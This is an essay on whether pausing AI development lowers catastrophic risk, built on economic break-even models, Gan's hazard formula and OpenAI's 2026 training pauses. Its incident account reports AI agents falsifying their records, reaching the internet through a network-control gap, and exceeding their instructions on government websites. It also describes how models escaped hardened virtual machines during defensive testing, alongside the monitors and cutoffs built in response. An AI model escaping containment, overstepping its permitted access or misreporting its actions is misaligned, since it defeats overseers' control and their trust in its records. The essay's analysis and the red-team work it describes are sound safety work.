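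Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that safety research needs real systems to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence, so they mostly worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. Belrose also thinks that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so a ban on capabilities research could stifle alignment research.

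Researchers now have plenty to study, and a little more time can greatly change what they find. Cotra's team discovered on its second-to-last day that the agents had tried to falsify their records, so a shorter investigation would have missed this. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit but later invited the team back twice.

Time can also let oversight catch up. On 16 November OpenAI described a pilot programme in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the programme's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could partly address Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope for jobs at the company. But OpenAI set up the programme while still developing new models, so this improvement didn't require a pause.

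### What OpenAI's pauses produced

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training and wrote new rules to keep control of models in development. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

About a month later, on 20 September, another agent found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the public internet during training. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search instead. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company admitted that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the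 model couldn't reach the live internet.

At the same time, OpenAI was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI resumed on 1 October and said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

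The changes that followed were mostly about containment:

- Frontier training now takes place offline. Monitors stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
- OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.
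- The company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).
- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that developers should have to document a frontier reinforcement learning run's safety before continuing it. It describes a full safety case, like those in aviation, as something to work towards.

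These changes make it harder for a model to escape but do much less to stop it from trying. The September escape happened after the first pause and its new rules, so that pause left gaps.

The second pause, however, would have had to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.003 percentage points to break even at *a* = 15%, even if it had delayed everything AI does by eleven days. The true delay was probably much shorter, because other companies kept working. Nobody has measured how much the pause lowered the risk, but the chance to find several escape routes before a more capable model did could easily have lowered it by that much.

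### When another month is worth waiting

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a more general model for judging a delay. It covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost all intellectual work. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

The danger in the model comes partly from using an AI system, which adds risk every month, and partly from building a stronger one, which adds risk with each advance. A pause stops the advances, but people remain exposed to the systems they already have. Meanwhile, safety research makes all later systems less dangerous. Waiting a little longer lowers the total risk if

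*m* × *A* > *w*

*A* is the hazard still ahead, which for small risks is roughly the chance of a catastrophe during the rest of development. *m* is the share of that hazard that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the monthly hazard while development is paused.

Suppose the remaining development carries a 20% risk and a month of research would remove a twentieth of it. Waiting a month then lowers the risk by about one percentage point. If existing systems add 0.2 points of risk a month, waiting is worthwhile. Later, when the remaining risk is only 4%, the same research lowers it by 0.2 points. If the more powerful systems in use by then add 0.5 points a month, waiting makes people less safe.

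Bostrom's stopping rule has the same form, but he counts ordinary deaths during the delay as a harm of waiting. Gan leaves out disease, so this condition shows only whether a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and waiting lowers the risk until about the sixteenth month. But Gan chose the 8.3% to match the AI Futures Project's guess about a strict safety regime, so that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The model therefore isn't evidence that a pause would work that well.

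The next table uses Gan's formula to calculate how much a one-year pause at the start would lower risk if the initial risk were different or research were less productive. These results don't come from the paper.

| Risk at full speed | Research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | A tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 points | 18 points | 2.9 points |
| 10% | 6.2 points | 3.8 points | 0.75 points |
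| 5% | 3.1 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.08 points |

A one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.76 percentage points when AI would prevent every death (*a* = 100%), or by 0.11 points when AI would prevent 15% of deaths (*a* = 15%). At *a* = 15%, the delay is therefore worthwhile everywhere in the table except the bottom right corner. At *a* = 100%, it isn't worthwhile if the risk is 1%, or if the risk is 5% or 10% and research is only a tenth as productive. Barnett expects a pause to lower the risk by a tiny amount at most, which amounts to assuming that research is even less productive than that.

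Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to finish development no more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. With a ceiling of about 5% a month for three companies combined, the final system would start out 57 times too dangerous, and researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they used all the companies' computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, the work would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

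One policy that can keep them puts all computing power into safety for a year, then repeats the original path of development. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs a much smaller share and most can still go to safety. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

The delay leaves customers without AI services for two and a half years, and they lose 13% of the services' value over five years. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a milder policy would be enough, and the five-year loss would fall to about 4%. Measuring how well safety research works could therefore considerably reduce the welfare lost.

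The model gives only limited support to Bostrom's late pause. In the main scenario, a one-year pause works best at the start. The best date moves to the ninth month only if research productivity triples as AI improves and half of what researchers learned earlier stops being useful. But the model starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering, so even its earliest pause would have counted as late in 2023.

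### How a pause can backfire

In Gan's model, slowing development raises the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. Limiting research to a small share of computing power, for example, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could do harm, besides postponing AI's benefits.

A pause could push development to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or underground. A treaty might also leave the countries that obeyed it behind those that cheated. These are ways a pause could fail, as one reader who supports a global pause objected, but nobody can choose a pause that is certain to succeed. If a successful pause would lower the risk by four percentage points and a failed pause would raise it by one point, attempting a pause makes people safer only if the chance of success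 is above 20%.

Computing power could pile up during a pause and cause a burst of progress when it ended. In Gan's scenario, if computing power keeps doubling every six months, a year's pause at the start shortens the remaining 18 months of development to about 11. The final system then arrives only about five months late, so people lose less of its benefit, but they also have less time to examine each new system. In Gan's model, the faster progress is safer because people spend less time with dangerous systems. That result assumes that building a stronger system is equally dangerous at any speed, which seems optimistic.

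The reader answered that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That would require governments to control much more than a few large training runs. Bostrom worries that the powers needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. The reader compared the task to controlling nuclear material, which hasn't required a totalitarian state. The comparison works fairly well for large data centres but poorly for algorithms, which people can copy.

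An exemption for national security could move frontier work from companies into military programmes. Outside investigators would probably find it much harder to examine an accident there than METR did at OpenAI.

Badly designed rules could replace useful safety work with paperwork. Regulators can avoid this more easily than in 2023 because they can now require specific measures that developers have tried, such as offline training. They would still struggle to write a good test for whether a model is aligned.

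Barnett and wolajacy also fear that a temporary pause could become permanent. The reader thinks any realistic global pause would last until the world agreed to lift it, which partly concedes the point. But a pause can't both last forever and end in a sudden burst of progress, so counting the full harm of both outcomes would overstate the danger.

Some of the objections fit a pause in 2023 better than one in 2026. Bostrom warns that if a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. The reader thinks this may have been a fair objection in 2023 but is unlikely to apply now. Bostrom also worries that people would miss the chance to adapt to weaker AI, but they are already using it and could continue during a pause. Belrose's complaint about having nothing to study is weaker now for the same reason. The dangers of cheating, military exemptions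 and accumulated computing power remain.

### Pausing alone or together

Scott Alexander complains that people who argue about a pause are often discussing different proposals. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter wants the United States and China to stop training new models at the same time, and says people in both countries could keep using the AI they already have. The opponent keeps replying that China would keep advancing while America paused.

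Several readers thought the dialogue was unfair to opponents. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that there are good objections to a pause, including doubts about whether China would agree or keep its word. He complained that people rarely discuss these objections in public debate because they wrongly insist that a pause has to be unilateral.

Some campaigners would support a pause by the leading country alone, arguing that it would slow AI progress worldwide. Other people who worry about existential risk think this would waste the American lead, leaving less room to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous and extra time is worth more.

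The disagreement depends largely on how long the pause would last. Suppose the leading developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a year of safety work would halve that, and a rival's system would have a 20% chance. A year-long pause by the leader alone would then reduce the overall risk only if the rival had less than a one-in-three chance of launching first. The AI Futures Project, as Gan reports, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those estimates, a lone pause of a few months is fairly safe, but one of several years would almost certainly give the rival the lead.

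A conditional pause can avoid some of this danger. A government can promise to stop only if its rivals do, which protects its lead but requires a way to check on them. A developer can decide in advance to stop when a test or an incident reveals a problem, and to resume after fixing it. OpenAI's September pause was roughly of this kind, and was short enough that the company didn't need anyone else's agreement.

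Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, and a delay that long would require a deal with China. Condon reports that Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with President Xi Jinping and to coordinate on safety, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
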